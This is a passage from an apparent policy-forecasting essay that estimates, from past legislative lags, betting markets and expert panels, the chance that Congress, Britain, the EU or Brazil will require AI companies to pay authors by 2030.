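The best-supported adjustment to past lags is a shorter wait for an official inquiry. In the twenty cases, officials first took up the complaint after a median of about ten years, and the shortest wait was about four. Brazil, the United States, Britain, India and the EU had all taken a first step on payment for AI training data within three years of ChatGPT's release.

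Counting from the first inquiry or bill, legislatures passed laws at a rate of 14.6 per cent a year. That implies a 27 per cent chance of a law by the end of 2028, 47 per cent by 2030 and 76 per cent by 2035. A constant rate also fits the data better when counting from that point than when counting from launch. It predicts that nine of the twenty groups would have had a law within four years of that point, and nine did.

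The figures are still too high for most countries, because the twenty cases include few inquiries that led nowhere. They also hide large differences between legislatures:

| Legislature | Laws in the four cases | Years of waiting since first inquiry or bill | Rate a year | Chance over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 3 | 10.2 | 29% | 75% |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 22.1 | 4.5% | 17% |
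| US Congress | 1 | 33.7 | 3.0% | 11% |
| All twenty waits | 15 | 102.6 | 14.6% | 47% |

A rate based on one law is very uncertain, and another American success would double it. Still, Congress's record is a better basis for forecasting what Congress will do than South Korea's record is.

The EU's 75 per cent needs correcting in the other direction. Only the European Commission can propose a law there, and the earlier lags are measured from when the Commission took up the subject. On payment for AI training, the first step was a draft report in a parliamentary committee. If the Commission began work in January 2027 and took its usual 3.1 to 3.6 years, a law would arrive between February and August 2030. If the Commission began a year later, the law would miss the deadline.

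A pending bill should move the estimate very little. The twenty cases don't show whether bills and inquiries have different effects, because the clock starts with whichever came first. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) found 1,065 AI bills active in American states in 2025, in a Vanderbilt University database, and very few became law. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) reported dozens more bills in Congress. A bill that has passed one chamber, like Brazil's, deserves more weight, but how much more is a matter of judgement.

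The evidence that organised claimants get laws sooner is suggestive at best. Once officials had taken up the complaint, publishers got laws at a rate of 22 per cent a year and other claimants at 13 per cent. Because only four of the laws were for publishers, their true rate could be anywhere from about half to about five times that of other claimants. A forecaster may reasonably raise the estimated rate a little for news publishers and lower it for illustrators, though more because of Olson's theory than because of these figures.

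How much to adjust the forecast for trade pressure is almost entirely a matter of judgement. Since President Trump's tariff threats began in February 2025, the only groups in the table still waiting for a first law outside the United States have been Britain's drivers and performers, whose combined wait in that time is less than four years. Australia passed its levy despite the threats, while Canada gave up its digital services tax. Lowering the forecast chances for Brazil and Britain seems right, but the record does not show by how much. For Congress, the equivalent pressure is the wish to keep American developers ahead of foreign ones.

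Reasonable estimates of the chance of a law by the end of 2030 that makes AI companies pay authors are about 10 per cent for Congress, 15 per cent for Britain, 25 per cent for the EU and 35 per cent for Brazil. The American and British estimates stay close to those legislatures' own records. The other two involve much more guesswork, since the EU has not started and Brazil was not among the twenty cases. The chance that at least one of the four will pass such a law cannot be lower than Brazil's and is probably a little under half.

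No legislature has begun an inquiry into compensation for young people whom employers did not hire, so the launch clock applies and the starting figure for 2030 is 10 to 19 per cent. That figure should probably be lower, because these claimants are unorganised and cannot easily show their loss. A popular policy may also help them without being a correction. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of the economists surveyed supported retraining for workers affected by AI, against 37 per cent for a universal basic income and 14 per cent for a job guarantee. A legislature could pay for retraining out of general taxation, without charging AI companies.

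### A bet on Congress

In August 2023 the American policy analyst Samuel Hammond bet Ezra Brodey that Congress would pass a major AI law and the president would sign it by 10 January 2025. Hammond stood to win $400 or lose $800. He gave his reasons in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023). To count, the law had to make a substantial change in one of several listed fields, which ranged from privacy to the training of models, but it did not have to be good or comprehensive.

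Hammond was risking $800 to win $400, so the bet was worth taking only if he put the chance above two-thirds. Yet he wrote that the probability "may not be high in absolute terms". Perhaps he cared more about making a public commitment than about the odds.

Hammond acknowledged that Congress usually does nothing, that it had a backlog of defence and aviation bills, and that 2024 was an election year. But he argued that base rates mislead when long quiet periods alternate with sudden action. In 2020, also an election year, Congress drafted and passed the $2.2 trillion CARES Act within two weeks of the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic. Hammond expected a similar shock from AI within 12 to 18 months. He also thought that Democrats would hurry to legislate because they were likely to lose the Senate, and that AI companies, which were asking for regulation, would not oppose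 it.

The election had the opposite effect. Axios (2024) reported on 12 December that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had agreed with the Republican Speaker of the House to finish AI legislation that year. After Senate Republicans won the election, they had little reason to compromise in December when they could write the legislation themselves in January. They abandoned more than a year of work, so Hammond almost certainly lost his $800 bet.

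Hammond was right that legislatures act suddenly, as fourteen of the fifteen laws came within six years. But that pattern does not show when the next burst will start, and he needed it to fall within a particular 17 months. Even if he had been sure that a busy period had already begun, a rate of 18 per cent a year would have given him only a 25 per cent chance. His definition covered far more than payment laws, so the right figure was higher, though it is hard to see how it reached two-thirds.

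He also noted that the Senate's defence bill of July 2023 mentioned "artificial intelligence" 131 times. Most of the mentions concerned matters such as a competition to detect deepfakes and a new post at the State Department. Activity of this kind in Congress is easy to count, but it is a poor substitute for an enforceable duty.

### What forecasters expect now

Forecasting platforms ask mostly about AI safety, and mostly about the United States. By mid-2026, 820 people had forecast on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which covers 2026. *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026) explains that a similar question on Polymarket, where people bet real money, counted only statutes. An older forecast, quoted in Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), concerns compulsory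 safety checks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports when a panel of AI experts expected the US, Britain or the EU to restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds.

| Question | Deadline | Chance | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US safety statute or executive order (Metaculus) | end of 2026 | 21% | mid-2026 |
| US safety statute (Polymarket) | end of 2026 | 13% | May 2026 |
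| US safety checks, by law, regulation or executive order (Metaculus) | January 2029 | 35% | August 2025 |
| Release restricted by the US, Britain or the EU (expert panel) | 2028, 2030, 2034 | 25%, 50%, 75% | May to June 2026 |
| Payment law, at Congress's own rate of 3% a year | end of 2028, 2030, 2035 | 6%, 11%, 24% | December 2026 |

The forecasters' figures are several times the computed ones, mostly because the forecasters' questions count more kinds of action. A president can issue an executive order in a day, which probably explains the difference between 21 and 13 per cent for the same year, although the two questions also differ in other ways and Polymarket's traders had staked only about $99,000. The expert panel's question covers regulators as well as legislatures, in any of three governments. Safety rules also cost the companies much less than a payment law would.

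A government's executive branch can act quickly under existing powers. On 12 June 2026, two days after the panel's survey closed, the US government used its export powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not settle the panel's question, because Anthropic had already released the models. No government has a comparable power to make AI companies pay authors, so authors have to wait for a legislature or a court to require payment.

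The closest question to payment is an option in Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, a play-money market where 21 traders put the chance that Congress would restrict training on copyrighted material before 3 January 2027 at 20 per cent. That estimate is probably out of date, because the same traders gave only 43 per cent to restrictions on pornographic deepfakes, and Congress passed a law on that subject in spring 2025. If the traders were looking about two years ahead, Congress's own rate would have given 6 per cent. Their question was also broader, because a law requiring consent would satisfy it even if it created no right to payment.

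Experts who discuss Congress directly tend towards the lower numbers. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports that in early 2025 a panel of 24 American specialists thought comprehensive federal action on catastrophic risks unlikely in the near term. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd gave a final forecast of 1 per cent for a substantive AI law before 2026, and none passed. People made the last forecasts just before the deadline, which makes their accuracy less impressive.

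A federal law could make payment less likely by overriding state AI laws. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would override them, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Traders in Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, another small play-money market, put the chance of some such override at 24 per cent. An override that covered payments would stop state legislatures from requiring them, and in the ride-hailing cases California and Washington State acted while Congress did nothing.

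### Are calendar years the wrong unit?

All these calculations assume that AI changes an industry as fast as streaming did. If AI instead changes an industry as much in two years as Spotify did in ten, the losses will appear sooner, voters will notice them sooner, and forecasts based on past lags will be too long. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters on the expert panel agreed that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

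Suppose the objection is right and each year of AI counts as two. The claimants have then waited the equivalent of eight years, where S is 0.90, and by the end of 2030 they will have waited the equivalent of just over sixteen, where S is 0.33. The chance of a law by then is 63 per cent (1 − 0.33 ÷ 0.90) instead of 10 per cent.

But a legislature's timetable does not speed up with the technology. Bills that Congress has not passed die when its two-year term ends. In December 2024 the sponsors of bills on AI auditing, testing and a federal AI safety institute were planning to start again in the next Congress. Pending bills will die again on 3 January 2027, leaving two full Congresses before the end of 2030. American songwriters needed seven, counting from the one that received their first bill. Elections also shorten the working year. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’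 Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) reported in April that the midterms had tightened the calendar for the AI framework the White House wanted, and that Congress also had to deal with the Iran war and government funding.

The EU's record supports the same conclusion. News, app stores and ride-hailing grew at very different speeds, yet the time from first inquiry to law was almost the same for all three.

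Speed seems to shorten the time before officials take up a complaint. That stage took about ten years in the typical earlier case and less than three for complaints about payment for AI training. Counting from the first inquiry already allows for this, and raises the chance of a law by 2030 from 10 per cent to 47 before any allowance for the particular legislature. Doubling the speed of the remaining stages as well would count the same advantage twice.

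An emergency could still shorten the lag, as the pandemic did. San Francisco capped delivery commissions 24 days after its stay-at-home order, and a sudden wave of layoffs might prompt a similarly fast response. Karger and colleagues' forecasters did not expect such a wave. Even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, they thought the share of American adults in the labour force would fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. A loss spread over two decades would give legislatures time to act, but it might never look urgent enough in any one year to make them do so. If the losses came all at once, the quickest response would probably be public money, as in the CARES Act, and that would not require AI companies to pay anything.
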